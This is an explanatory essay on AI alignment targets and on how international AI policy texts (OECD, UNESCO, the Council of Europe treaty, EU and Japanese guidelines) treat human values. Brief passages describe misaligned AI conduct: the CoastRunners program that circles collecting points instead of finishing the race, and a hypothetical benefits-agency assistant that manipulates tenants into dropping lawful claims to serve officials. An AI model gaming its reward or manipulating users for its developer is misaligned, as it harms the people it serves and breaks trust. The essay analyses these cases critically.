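# Human values in AI policy texts: concepts, sources and the influence of philosophers' work on alignment

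## Alignment targets and the policy texts on AI values

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match a chosen standard, called the alignment target. The target could be a person's instructions, that person's preferences or a set of moral values. Philosophers and computer scientists who study alignment disagree about which target is right and who may choose it. Governments have addressed a similar question since 2018 in treaties, recommendations, declarations and guidelines on the values that AI should respect, including human rights, fairness and human dignity. These policy texts share a good deal of vocabulary with the philosophers' work, but that does not settle the historical question of whether they drew on it or grew separately out of human-rights law and applied ethics.

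### The technical and the normative problem

The best-known account of what alignment involves is *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020), by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. It splits the work into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to make a system follow a standard reliably, which is hard even for simple standards. For example, researchers trained a program to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, and it circled collecting points instead of finishing the race. The normative part is which standard the system ought to follow. Technical skill cannot settle this, because a method that made any system follow any standard would work just as well for a cruel standard.

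Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem now and load in whatever values people settle on later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This suits moral theories that tell people to maximise some good, such as utilitarianism with happiness. It suits theories of rights much less well, since a right forbids certain acts however much good they would do. The choice of training method may therefore narrow the choice of values. Engineers also cannot avoid the normative problem by letting a system learn values from human behaviour, because somebody must still decide whose behaviour to include, and people's actual choices can be wrong.

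The point about reinforcement learning is slightly dated, because developers now also give models written principles. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites one such method, Constitutional AI, in which a "constitution" spells out the desired behaviour and ethical principles. A developer can quite easily write a right into such a document, but whether the model then keeps to it is a technical matter. The same paper holds that the two parts still constrain each other, because working out the ideal decision often takes too much computation, so a system has to approximate it.

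Other writers consider the split too coarse. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, finds it common and convenient but argues that it hides how the two parts interact. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the normative problem from an epistemic one (what people in fact want, and what an action will lead to) and a dynamic one (the target itself changes over time). *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) raises the more fundamental objection that both parts of the split concern a system's objectives, which leaves out the institutions that decide whose values count and that later correct the system. This objection is fair, and it matters for policy because governments work mostly through institutions. The split is still useful for reading policy texts, because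 even a vague list of values is an answer to the normative problem.

Researchers themselves are often vague about what AI should be aligned with. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) collects definitions under which a system should match human values, its designers' goals or the norms of its user community. It argues that the single word "alignment" hides moral disagreements behind technical language. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers often leave the underlying moral concept unspecified and say too little about which population a system should serve.

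### Six targets and a benefits agency

Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets. An invented case shows how these similar-sounding targets differ. A benefits agency runs an AI assistant that answers questions from the public. Its officials want to cut spending, so they want the assistant to discourage claims, including lawful ones. Their instruction to the assistant, which does not state this aim, is to tell every enquirer which documents a claim requires and what the penalties are for a false one. A covering memo, which the assistant also receives, gives the aim as fewer claims. A tenant who qualifies for housing support asks whether to apply.

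If the target is *instructions*, the system does what the person in charge tells it to do. The assistant lists only the documents and the penalties. The tenant gets a discouraging but accurate answer and may well apply anyway. Literal obedience happens to protect the tenant here, although it is usually the danger with this target. Gabriel gives the example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for.

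A system aligned with *expressed intentions* does what the person means. The assistant takes the memo into account, dwells on the penalties, and gives the tenant the impression that applying is hardly worth the trouble. Gabriel approves of research that closes the gap between instruction and intention, but warns that people can intend harmful or unethical things. In this example, closing the gap makes the assistant serve the officials better but harms the tenant.

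*Revealed preferences* are the preferences that a person's behaviour shows. If the officials have a record of praising staff who turn claimants away, their behaviour shows the same preference as the memo. The tenant's behaviour is harder to interpret if the tenant has never claimed anything. Gabriel notes that many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour. The tenant may not want the money, may not know about it, or may be afraid of the agency. He adds that preferences adapt, so people who have long gone without learn to expect little. An assistant that took the tenant's past silence for a preference would discourage the tenant further because the tenant had been discouraged before.

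*Informed preferences* are what a person would want if they were rational and fully informed. The tenant would very probably want to apply after learning of the entitlement. Some of the officials might drop the policy once they saw what it did to people, but others could know everything and still continue it. Gabriel, following David Hume, accepts that a person can be fully informed and reason soundly about means while pursuing any end.

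If the target is *interests*, the system does what is objectively good for a person. Help with the rent is good for the tenant, so the assistant helps with the claim. But if the tenant did not qualify, the assistant would have the same reason to help them get the payment with a false statement. Gabriel gives the example of theft, which may be in a person's interest even though they are not entitled to do it. Taxpayers and other claimants also have interests, and the target includes no rule for weighing them against the tenant's.

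With the last target, *values*, the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. If the society values honest administration and equal treatment under the law, the assistant tells the tenant about the entitlement, helps with a lawful claim and refuses to help with a false one. This target handles the case best of the six, but the result depends on whose values are used. If officials sincerely believe that claimants are idlers, an assistant aligned with their values would go back to discouraging people.

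So the answer depends as much on whose standard it is as on which kind. Gabriel worked out the six targets mainly for one person directing one system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) considers four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer (a category that includes states) and society. It counts an assistant as misaligned when it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. One of the failures it lists is an assistant that manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals, which fits the agency well if the agency built the assistant. The officials might reply that they are acting for the taxpayer, and so for society, but that reply is weak because the legislature has already decided, on society's behalf, who qualifies. This rebuttal relies on the principle that the law settles entitlement, which the four-party scheme does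 not supply. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues accept that what counts as disproportionate depends on principles that a society has to choose by a fair process.

Gabriel's own conclusion in 2020 was similar. He preferred a target made of principles, which would leave room for human direction but set limits on it. Since reasonable people disagree about morality, he thought the task was to find principles they could accept as fair, and he proposed three ways to look for them:

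- an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people with different moral outlooks already accept, each for reasons of their own;
- a veil of ignorance, behind which people would choose principles without knowing their own place in society or their own moral beliefs;
- social choice, which combines people's actual views by adding up preferences or by voting and discussion.

### The policy texts and their legal force

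Governments can state which values AI should respect in several legal forms. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, once it is in force. A European Union regulation is law across the EU. Recommendations, leaders' declarations, codes of conduct, national strategies and guidelines are soft law. They state commitments or give advice, and no court enforces them as such.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Unlike OECD Decisions, Recommendations do not legally bind members, but governments that adhere to this one make a political commitment to do their best to carry it out. It had 47 adherents, including the EU, when the OECD revised it in May 2024 (OECD, 2024). UNESCO, the United Nations agency for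 education, science and culture, recommends that its member states apply its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) "on a voluntary basis", so that text is not legally binding either.

The one treaty is the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* from the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the EU. The treaty obliges states to act, but it has large gaps. It does not cover national defence, states need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it mostly excludes research on systems that nobody can use yet. For private companies, each state may either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles to companies through its Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Overheid.nl's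 *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, the Dutch government's record of changes to the treaty.

The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). As of 29 June, however, the Dutch record listed only one ratification, so the treaty was binding in form but did not yet bind anyone. That ratification was the EU's, which does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member state.

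The main international texts are these. National strategies and the guidelines of expert groups appeared alongside them.

| Date | Text or event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | An OECD committee agrees to form an expert group on AI principles | Preparatory work |
| 13 February 2019 | Council of Europe ministers' declaration on manipulation by algorithms | Soft law |
| 22 May 2019 | OECD Recommendation (revised November 2023 and May 2024) | Soft law |
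| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles, drawn from the OECD text | Soft law |
| 8 April 2020 | Council of Europe ministers' recommendation on algorithms and human rights | Soft law |
| 23 November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation | Soft law |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Soft law |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit | Soft law |
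| 17 May 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention (signing began on 5 September) | Treaty |
| 13 June 2024 | EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Binding EU law |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies the Framework Convention | Step towards entry into force |

### Duties on people, standards for systems

Most of these texts set out what people and organisations should do, whereas an alignment target describes how a system behaves. Under the OECD's principle on human rights, "AI actors", the people and organisations that play an active part in building, deploying or running a system, should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. UNESCO likewise wants "all actors" in a system's life cycle to respect its values. The Framework Convention places the duty on states, and many of its articles open with "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". According to the explanatory report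 published with it (Council of Europe, 2024), the treaty is not meant to regulate AI technologies "as such".

The OECD and UNESCO texts contain partial exceptions. One OECD principle concerns the systems themselves, which should be robust, secure and safe, and which people should be able to override or shut down. This principle covers reliability and control, so an assistant that reliably discouraged lawful claims could satisfy it. UNESCO comes closer to setting a target when it refers to AI technologies that "embody" its values and principles. But where those values conflict, it leaves people to balance them by assessing each case in context and consulting those concerned.

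In the benefits agency example, a state could act on its duties under the Framework Convention without deciding whether the assistant's alignment target should be intentions, interests or values. The convention covers public authorities, and its explanatory report lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses of AI that could lead to human-rights violations. For example, the state could ban memos like the one described, have caseworkers review the assistant's answers, or give claimants a way to complain. The agency could also fail in its duties by leaving claimants no remedy when something went wrong, even if the assistant described every entitlement perfectly.

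Someone has to translate the values in policy texts into alignment targets. An agency with a duty to respect the rule of law has a good reason to make its assistant state people's entitlements correctly, but the duty does not specify how the assistant should behave. Gabriel, who approached the same problem from the alignment side, observed that human-rights doctrine mainly governs how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what guidance it gives an artificial agent.

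This affects how much one can infer from what a text omits. If a treaty never distinguishes intentions from interests, its drafters may have read the alignment literature closely and left the distinction out because they had no use for it.

### Five kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether the philosophers' work influenced policy: dates, shared wording, citations, the membership of drafting groups, and the structure of the arguments.

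The OECD's experts held their last meeting in February 2019, and ministers adopted the Recommendation that May. A summary of Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) appeared on DeepMind's website on 13 January 2020, and the journal published the full article online on 1 October. The published article therefore cannot have shaped the OECD's original text, though it came early enough to have reached the drafters of the UNESCO Recommendation or the Framework Convention. Dates are less useful for judging the influence of the wider field, because similar ideas were already available to anyone drafting in 2018. For example, Gabriel quotes a warning the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in 1960, that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

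Shared wording is stronger evidence of borrowing when the words are unusual. "Fairness" and "human values" could have come from almost anywhere. For comparison, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention defines an AI system almost exactly as another international body, the OECD, did in November 2023, and the explanatory report acknowledges the source. The OECD wrote that a system's outputs "can" influence its surroundings, and the Council of Europe changed "can" to "may".

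Citations, where they exist, are the most direct evidence of influence. The same explanatory report lists the AI texts that negotiators took into account, all of them by governments or international organisations. This suggests that philosophers had little direct influence, but diplomats rarely cite scholarship, and a philosopher's idea could have reached them through one of the listed texts. Policy can also influence philosophy. Gabriel's article discusses human-rights doctrine and existing codes of AI ethics at length, so later policy texts may resemble it because it drew on earlier ones.

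An alignment researcher's name on a list of drafting group members or observers would show that the researcher had an opportunity to contribute, but it would take meeting minutes or successive drafts to show that they changed anything. The OECD's group had more than 50 experts from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and universities. The treaty negotiations admitted 68 representatives of civil society and industry as observers.

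The structure of an argument is harder to judge but may be the best evidence of the philosophers' influence. In alignment-target analysis, philosophers typically compare possible targets, show where each goes wrong, and then ask how people who disagree about morality could choose one fairly. Some policy passages resemble this but may have a different source. UNESCO admits that its values can conflict and calls for consultation and "ethical deliberation" to deal with the conflict, but it also requires any limit on a right to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, which are the familiar tests of human-rights law. A better sign of the philosophers' influence would be a step that rights law gives no reason to take, such as distinguishing what a user intends from what is good for that user in order to decide which a system should follow.

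## Human-centred values

The OECD's 2019 AI principles include one headed "Human-centred values and fairness" but do not define "human-centred". The EU and Japan use "human-centric" in much the same way. The term was already in use by 2015, when the Japanese technology company Fujitsu released an AI product called Human Centric AI Zinrai. The term has at least three meanings, which drafters have often mixed together.

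### Three meanings and a care robot

*Held values* are whatever people care about, such as privacy, money, family honour or the survival of whales. Angel Gurría, then Secretary-General of the OECD, seems to have had this sense in mind in May 2019 when he called for AI that "respects our values and laws", in a statement published by AIhub. *Human primacy* is the idea that human interests come first when they conflict with something else, such as scientific progress or efficiency. *User-centred design* means building a product around the needs and abilities of its users, for example with large buttons and plain language.

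Suppose an 85-year-old widow lives alone with a care robot that reminds her to take her pills and calls for help if she falls. Her son and daughter pay for the robot and want its camera on day and night. Her mind is clear, and she does not want them watching her in the bedroom or bathroom.

The values people hold cannot settle the dispute, because everyone involved has some. The mother values her privacy, while her children value her safety and their own peace of mind. Even if a survey showed that most people side with the children, that would hardly oblige her to live with the camera. Gabriel's alignment target of values raises the same difficulty in the benefits agency case, where the result depended on whose values the assistant followed.

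Human primacy would put her interests ahead of the manufacturer's if the company wanted her footage to train its next model. It helps her much less against her children, because they are human beings too. She needs a further rule, for example that competent adults decide who may watch them at home.

With user-centred design, the answer depends on who the user is. A designer who had the mother in mind would fit a lens shutter that she could close without bending down. The children chose the robot and pay for it, so a designer might instead treat them as the users and give them a sharp picture and a reliable phone app, but the better these worked, the less privacy the mother would have.

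### Principle 1.2 in 2019

The OECD divided the principle, numbered 1.2, into two clauses. Clause (a) begins with AI actors' duty to respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law from a system's design to its retirement. Individuals who operate a system count as AI actors, so the children may well share this duty with the manufacturer.

The rest of clause (a) lists examples: freedom, dignity, autonomy, privacy and data protection, equality and non-discrimination, diversity, fairness, social justice and labour rights. Courts in many countries already enforce some of these, such as data protection, while others, such as social justice, are ideals that political parties disagree about. Neither clause uses the term "human-centred", so readers have to assume that the list explains the heading.

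On that reading, the phrase means human rights plus a few political ideals. The preamble supports this, because it cites the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the OECD's earlier instruments on privacy, cryptography and consumer protection, but no work of philosophy. An explanatory note on the OECD website adds consumer rights and commercial fairness, and briefly calls for "values-alignment".

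The mother could appeal to dignity, autonomy and privacy, and her children could appeal to well-being, which comes under principle 1.1. The OECD did not rank its principles and asks readers to consider them "as a whole", so the text alone does not settle the disagreement.

Under clause (b), AI actors should implement "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human determination", that suit the context and the state of the art. The OECD did not define "human determination" here, but the term presumably means that a person can make the decision instead of the system. The clause doesn't specify which person, so both the mother's shutter and a button that lets her children start recording would satisfy it.

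### The May 2024 revision

In an April 2024 report to ministers, the OECD (2024) found the principle still relevant but suggested a new heading to "better reflect the text". It also wanted the heading to mention privacy, which it had identified as one of the main risks of generative AI. Ministers adopted the OECD's revised text on 3 May.

| Part of principle 1.2 | 2019 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Human-centred values and fairness | "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", plus a mention of fairness and privacy |
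| Place of "human-centred" | Heading only | Clause (a), next to "democratic" |
| First items in the list | Freedom, dignity and autonomy | Non-discrimination and equality |
| Autonomy | "autonomy" | "autonomy of individuals" |
| False information | No mention | AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression |
| Human control | "human determination" | "human agency and oversight" |
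| Misuse | No mention | Safeguards should cover misuse, deliberate or not, and uses outside the intended purpose |

"Human-centred values" thus moved from the heading to the list of things that AI actors should respect. It still has no definition. The April report explains the new heading and the additions on misinformation and misuse, but gives no reason for moving the phrase. The OECD may have wanted to keep familiar words while giving more prominence to terms with a settled legal meaning. It has kept the idea, since its *AI principles* web page still has the heading "Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence".

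Two of the changes might help the mother a little. The phrase "autonomy of individuals" makes it harder for her children to argue that the whole family should decide. Under the other change, the manufacturer should have a safeguard against uses outside the intended purpose, such as the children using a camera sold for detecting falls to see who visits her. That addition doesn't help her if the manufacturer sells the robot as a round-the-clock monitor.

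### The people who drafted it

The OECD's expert group met in Paris in September and November 2018, at MIT in January 2019 and in Dubai that February. An OECD committee of government delegates then turned the group's proposals into a draft Recommendation and approved the final version in mid-March. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which had two researchers in the group, also notes in *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* that the OECD reviewed and developed the proposals.

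The OECD lists 55 members of the group. National delegations supplied 31, mostly officials from ministries and agencies for industry, technology or communications, and the European Commission sent two more. Four members represented business, including employees of IBM and Microsoft. Two came from trade union bodies and two from civil society, including Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center. One came from the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. The other 13 were invited experts, among them Verity Harding, who co-led DeepMind's Ethics & Society unit, and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director. The chair was Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee that received the group's proposals.

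None of the 55 is listed with a philosophy post. The Jason Stanley on the list led design research at ElementAI and is not the American philosopher of that name. The OECD also thanks 17 other contributors and gives no philosophy post for any of them. Job titles are incomplete evidence, because an official may have studied philosophy, and Harding and Clark, who worked at companies with an interest in alignment, could have passed on ideas from colleagues. Still, the group was mainly officials, lobbyists, lawyers and technologists, and principle 1.2 reads like the work of such a group.

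The list mentions two subgroups, one on what AI is and one on the stages of a system's life. An abstract of the group's report, published by the OECD, highlights the same two subjects. The experts apparently put more organised effort into defining "AI system" than "human-centred".

### "Human-centric" in the EU and Japan

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had 52 members, was working on the same subject at the same time. It published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018 and, unlike the OECD, tried to define the term. According to the draft's glossary, a human-centric approach "strives to ensure that human values are always the primary consideration" and treats AI as a way to increase citizens' well-being.

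That definition conflates held values with human primacy, then adds well-being, which is different from both. Elsewhere the draft gives a more legal account, in which the human being "enjoys a unique status of primacy" under the rights in the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The two accounts can conflict. If constant monitoring would save the mother from dying alone after a fall, concern for her well-being is a reason to install the camera, but the draft also holds that individual freedom requires protection from surveillance, which supports her position. The High-Level Expert Group admits that there is "no set way to deal with such trade-offs" between the ethical principles it derives from these rights, and suggests going back to the treaties and the Charter. More practically, it wants vulnerable groups, including elderly people, to help design and test systems, so the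 manufacturer would at least have had to hear from people like her.

Japan's Cabinet Office followed in March 2019 with the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, drawn up by a council of academics, business executives and others. It starts from three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and sets out seven principles. The first, the Human-Centric Principle, contains all three meanings of the term. AI must not infringe the rights in Japan's constitution and in international standards. It should allow diverse people to pursue "their own well-being", which allows for whatever they value. Those who deploy it should consider user-friendliness, so that people with little money or technical skill can benefit too.

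The mother could make a good case from this text, because "their own well-being" suggests that her idea of a good old age counts for more than her children's. The Cabinet Office's principles also warn against using AI to control human behaviour through "the excessive pursuit of efficiency and convenience". User-friendliness again weakens her case, because her children are also users.

James Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* (2023) is the most detailed account of how Japan arrived at these principles, and draws on official documents and interviews with three committee members. Wright objects, with some justification, that the government's text subordinates the development of society to technology. A large part of the text concerns the changes people must make to build an "AI-Ready Society", which it defines as "a society adapted to the use of AI". That is an odd order of priorities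 for a document called "human-centric", although much of this adaptation is education, which could also help people to resist technology they do not want.

The texts also have common sources. Japan's principles cite the EU draft, and Wright found from the council's minutes that its members closely compared their wording with that of the EU guidelines. One member told Wright that the result contained no specifically Japanese values. Two professors, Osamu Sudoh and Susumu Hirano, sat on both the Japanese council, which Sudoh chaired, and the OECD's expert group. All three of Wright's interviewees believed that Japan's various guidelines had influenced the OECD. They had an obvious interest in believing so, but the overlap in membership makes the influence plausible.

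Wright also reports a possible route for ideas about alignment to reach the OECD. The council built on earlier guidelines from Japan's communications ministry. An interviewee said that the ministry's experts had combined existing principles, including those of the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI. Any ideas that took this route would have arrived as a short list of principles, without the philosophers' comparison of possible targets for alignment.

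### Human primacy and the Oviedo Convention

The EU group cited the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine as a precedent for its approach. The Council of Europe opened the convention for signature in Oviedo, Spain, on 4 April 1997. Article 2 puts a person's interests and welfare before "the sole interest of society or science". The word "sole" is important because, according to the *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), the interests of science and society come immediately after those of the individual, and the general interest takes priority only in very precise situations and under strict conditions.

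Article 2 ranks the individual above the collective. The drafters were thinking mainly of medical research, where a doctor may be tempted to treat a patient as a source of data. The principle also applies well to an AI company that wants footage from a bedroom, because the company is in a similar position to the doctor. It does not apply to a quarrel between a mother and her children, because Article 2 has no rule for ranking one individual against another.

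Article 5 of the convention is more relevant to the quarrel. It requires a person's free and informed consent to any medical intervention, and the Council of Europe explains that this rule restrains "paternalist approaches" that might ignore the patient's wishes. The article does not directly cover a camera, which is not a medical intervention, but a similar rule for care robots would settle the case in her favour. The EU group also adopted this idea, and its draft presents informed consent as the way to put autonomy into practice. Principle 1.2 of the OECD text lists autonomy but does not require consent.

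The EU group cited a treaty on biomedicine, which is direct evidence of where its idea of human primacy came from. Neither the OECD nor the Japanese council cites that treaty. The Japanese council could have taken the idea from the EU draft, which it does cite, but for the OECD the only evidence is a resemblance.

### The G20 and the case for a vague phrase

The G20 (2019), which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia as well as the large democracies, issued AI principles on 9 June 2019, eighteen days after the OECD. Apart from American spelling, its principle 1.2 is almost word for word the same as the OECD's, and a footnote acknowledges the OECD as the source. The G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the accompanying recommendations on national policy. It also left out the OECD's preamble and definitions, so its text does not define "AI actors" or mention the Universal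 Declaration of Human Rights.

Governments that disagree about democracy committed to "democratic values" remarkably quickly. Critics would say they could do so only because the words require little of anyone. Wright quotes Brent Mittelstadt's warning that widely accepted AI principles "hide deep political and normative disagreement", and Luke Munn's harsher view that such principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. Both were writing about AI ethics principles in general, but the care robot example suggests that they are right about principle 1.2, which tells an engineer that dignity and privacy matter but not whether the robot's camera should be on at night.

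The usual reply is that a vaguer phrase can win agreement where a precise one would fail. Wright has some direct evidence for this from an interviewee who helped to draft the communications ministry's guidelines. The interviewee recalled that computer scientists in the group thought humans would be unable to control AI in the future, while legal scholars insisted that humans must control it. The drafters chose abstract wording so that both sides could agree. The OECD's experts may have worked differently, but with so many governments and lobbies involved, they must have felt a similar pressure.

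Reaching this kind of agreement can mean leaving out important issues. The ministry's experts avoided the question of whether people can keep control of AI, a central problem in alignment. Later, members of the Cabinet Office's council considered a principle against military AI, in the spirit of the article of Japan's constitution that renounces war. According to Wright's interviewee, they dropped the principle to keep an international consensus possible.

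Agreement on the vague phrase may not be an overlapping consensus, which requires a shared principle, whatever each side's reasons for it. If two governments both endorse "democratic values" but one means contested elections and the other means rule by a single party in the people's name, they have agreed only on the words. The reply works better for items on the OECD's list that already have a fairly definite legal meaning, such as non-discrimination and data protection. Governments can also add detail later. According to the OECD's 2024 report, for example, the Netherlands has made a fundamental-rights assessment mandatory when public authorities use algorithms, though that would not help a widow whose children bought the robot privately.

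### Animals and nature

Another objection is that a standard centred on humans leaves out everything else. The strength of this objection depends on what "human-centred values" means. If it means the values people hold, it can include concern for animals and forests, since many people care about them, but they are then protected only as long as somebody cares. For example, a robot that follows its owner's values will feed her cat if she loves it, but may not if she dislikes cats.

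Human primacy looks worse for animals, although its history is less hostile to them than the name suggests. The Oviedo Convention puts the individual above science and society, but contains no rule placing humans above animals. The Council of Europe left animal and plant biology out of the convention's scope, except where it concerns human medicine or biology. The treaty therefore doesn't support reading "human-centric" today as permission to disregard animals, though it doesn't protect them either.

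The policy texts give nature more consideration than the phrase "human-centred values" suggests. The aim of the OECD's principle 1.1 is to benefit "people and the planet", and the 2024 revision added environmental sustainability to it. Neither version of the OECD's principles mentions animals, but the draft by the EU's High-Level Expert Group does, under the heading of avoiding harm. The group also accepted that people may value the Earth's resources for their own sake or only for their use to humans, and wrote that in either case developers should pay attention to the environment. This is closer to an overlapping consensus than anything in the OECD's principle 1.2, because people with either view can accept the same duty for their own reasons.

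## Ethical principles drawn from rights law and medical ethics

In its December 2018 draft, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out five ethics principles: do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. The draft presented them as consequences of the rights in EU law, but four of the five came from medical ethics, through a survey of AI guidelines that four of the group's members had helped to write. The draft therefore justifies one list in two ways that do not fit together very well.

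### From the Charter to informed consent

The group began its legal argument with the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. From these it picked out five families of rights that matter for AI: dignity, individual freedom, democracy and the rule of law, equality, and citizens' rights in their dealings with the state. These rights are the "bedrock" for ethical principles, abstract norms for anyone who builds, uses or regulates AI. The argument ends with what the group calls values, which give more concrete guidance on upholding the principles.

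The High-Level Expert Group illustrated this by deriving autonomy from dignity, and informed consent from autonomy. Respect for dignity means recognising that every human being has value, whatever their looks, job or country. Autonomy means that people, because they have this value, should be free to make choices about their own lives. Informed consent means that they have enough information to choose whether to develop, use or invest in an AI system.

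Article 1 of the Charter declares dignity inviolable, so a right to dignity is easy to derive from it. The only difficulty is scope, because the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but not companies in general. The group avoided this problem by offering voluntary guidance to everyone.

Deriving autonomy from dignity requires a further premise, because respect for a person's dignity can also be a reason to overrule their choices. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a mayor's ban on a nightclub event at which customers threw a man with dwarfism, holding that the event violated human dignity. The man, Manuel Wackenheim, was a willing, paid participant and opposed the ban. The group could have supplied the missing premise by adding, as Immanuel Kant argued, that people have dignity because they can set their own ends. That is a respectable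 philosophical view, but the Charter does not contain it.

The step from autonomy to informed consent is weaker than it looks. Suppose a plumber applying for a bank loan must first tick a box agreeing to have an AI system score her application. If every other bank in town requires the same, she can refuse only by going without a loan. Her consent is informed, but it does very little for her autonomy. Elsewhere in the draft, the group acknowledged the general problem, observing that consumers online "give consent without consideration". It also listed a right to opt out of AI decisions under the principle of autonomy. That right would help the plumber much more than the tick box, provided she could still get a loan, but the group did not use it in its argument from dignity to consent.

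The High-Level Expert Group also had doubts about the direction of the argument. It conceded that values "may often precede" rights and principles, and in a footnote it denied that values are derived from principles at all. It also called ethics "the foundation for" fundamental rights, while basing ethics on those same rights. A charitable reader could take this as what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two fit. That method would be defensible, but it would not derive the principles from law, and it would leave room for principles from other sources.

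### Four principles from medicine

In a footnote, the group traced four of its principles to *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, in which the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed them for medicine. Beneficence requires a doctor to do good, and non-maleficence requires a doctor to do no harm. Autonomy requires respect for the patient's own choices, and justice requires fair treatment of everyone who needs care. No principle always outranks the others, so a doctor has to weigh them in each case.

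Beauchamp and Childress thought of their four principles as part of a common morality that serious people everywhere share, and did not derive them from rights law. Beauchamp leaned towards utilitarianism and Childress towards an ethics of duty, but both could accept the same list. Medical ethics thus had a small working example of an overlapping consensus decades before Gabriel recommended looking for one in AI alignment.

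The list reached the EU group through Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, a paper that appeared on 26 November 2018, about three weeks before the draft. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, chaired the committee behind it. Floridi and three of the other authors, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the computer scientists Raja Chatila and Francesca Rossi, were also members of the expert group. The authors compared six earlier documents:

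- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference held under the auspices of the Future of Life Institute;
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI;
- the general principles in the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*;
- a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission;
- a report by a committee of the UK House of Lords;
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and campaign groups.

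Floridi and colleagues counted 47 principles in the six, though the expert group's figures for the same survey add up to 45. They compared these with the four medical principles and found an "impressive and reassuring" degree of overlap. They added one principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (people can understand how a system works) with accountability (somebody answers for what it does).

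Some of that overlap comes from the method, because categories as broad as "do good" can include almost anything. Beneficence covers both the Montreal text's goal of well-being for "all sentient creatures" and the IEEE text's goal of human well-being. A system that helped a farm keep more hens in less space would conflict with the first goal but not necessarily the second. The summary also draws on the Asilomar principles, which came from a community worried about controlling very capable AI, but none of its five principles addresses the central problem of alignment research, which is making a system follow a chosen standard.

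The legal account of the draft's origins has some basis. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The first theoretical input was the statement by the European Group on Ethics, which one of its representatives presented at the opening meeting in June 2018. The statement bases its nine principles on the EU Treaties and the Charter. The experts therefore started from EU rights, but then mostly used a list that others had already fitted to medical ethics. These sources correspond only loosely. Dignity, for example, is a principle in the statement, a part of beneficence in *AI4People*, and a right from which autonomy follows in the expert group's draft.

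### Van de Poel's method and a possible alignment target

The High-Level Expert Group drew on the work of Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, to translate values into engineering requirements. In his method, designers first specify a value and then operationalise it. The 2013 chapter that the group cites uses the example of housing for laying hens. Designers specify animal welfare as, among other things, enough living space, and then turn that into a minimum floor area per hen. The minimum area serves the goal of enough living space, which in turn serves animal welfare. The figure does not follow from the value by logic alone, so designers have to defend their choice.

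Van de Poel's method, applied to the bank, might start with autonomy and specify it as a chance to refuse automated scoring without penalty. The design requirement could be a button that sends the application to a loan officer, who must answer as quickly as the system would. An inspector could check whether the button exists and how long the officer takes. This result is more useful than the one the group's own chain produced. But Van de Poel puts values at the top, while the group put them below rights and principles, which may be why it needed the footnote denying that the principles produce values.

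The draft comes close to choosing an alignment target in its requirement to respect human autonomy. Under this requirement, a system that helps a user must promote that user's own preferences and give a central place to the user's well-being "as explicitly defined by the user her/himself". In Gabriel's terms, this mixes preferences and interests, because the system serves what is good for users and they decide what that is. The group adopted this position because it was worried about manipulative "nudging", and cited no alignment research for it. It did not discuss what a system should do when the user's preferences and well-being conflict, for example when a user who has defined well-being as getting eight hours of sleep asks for another episode at two in the morning.

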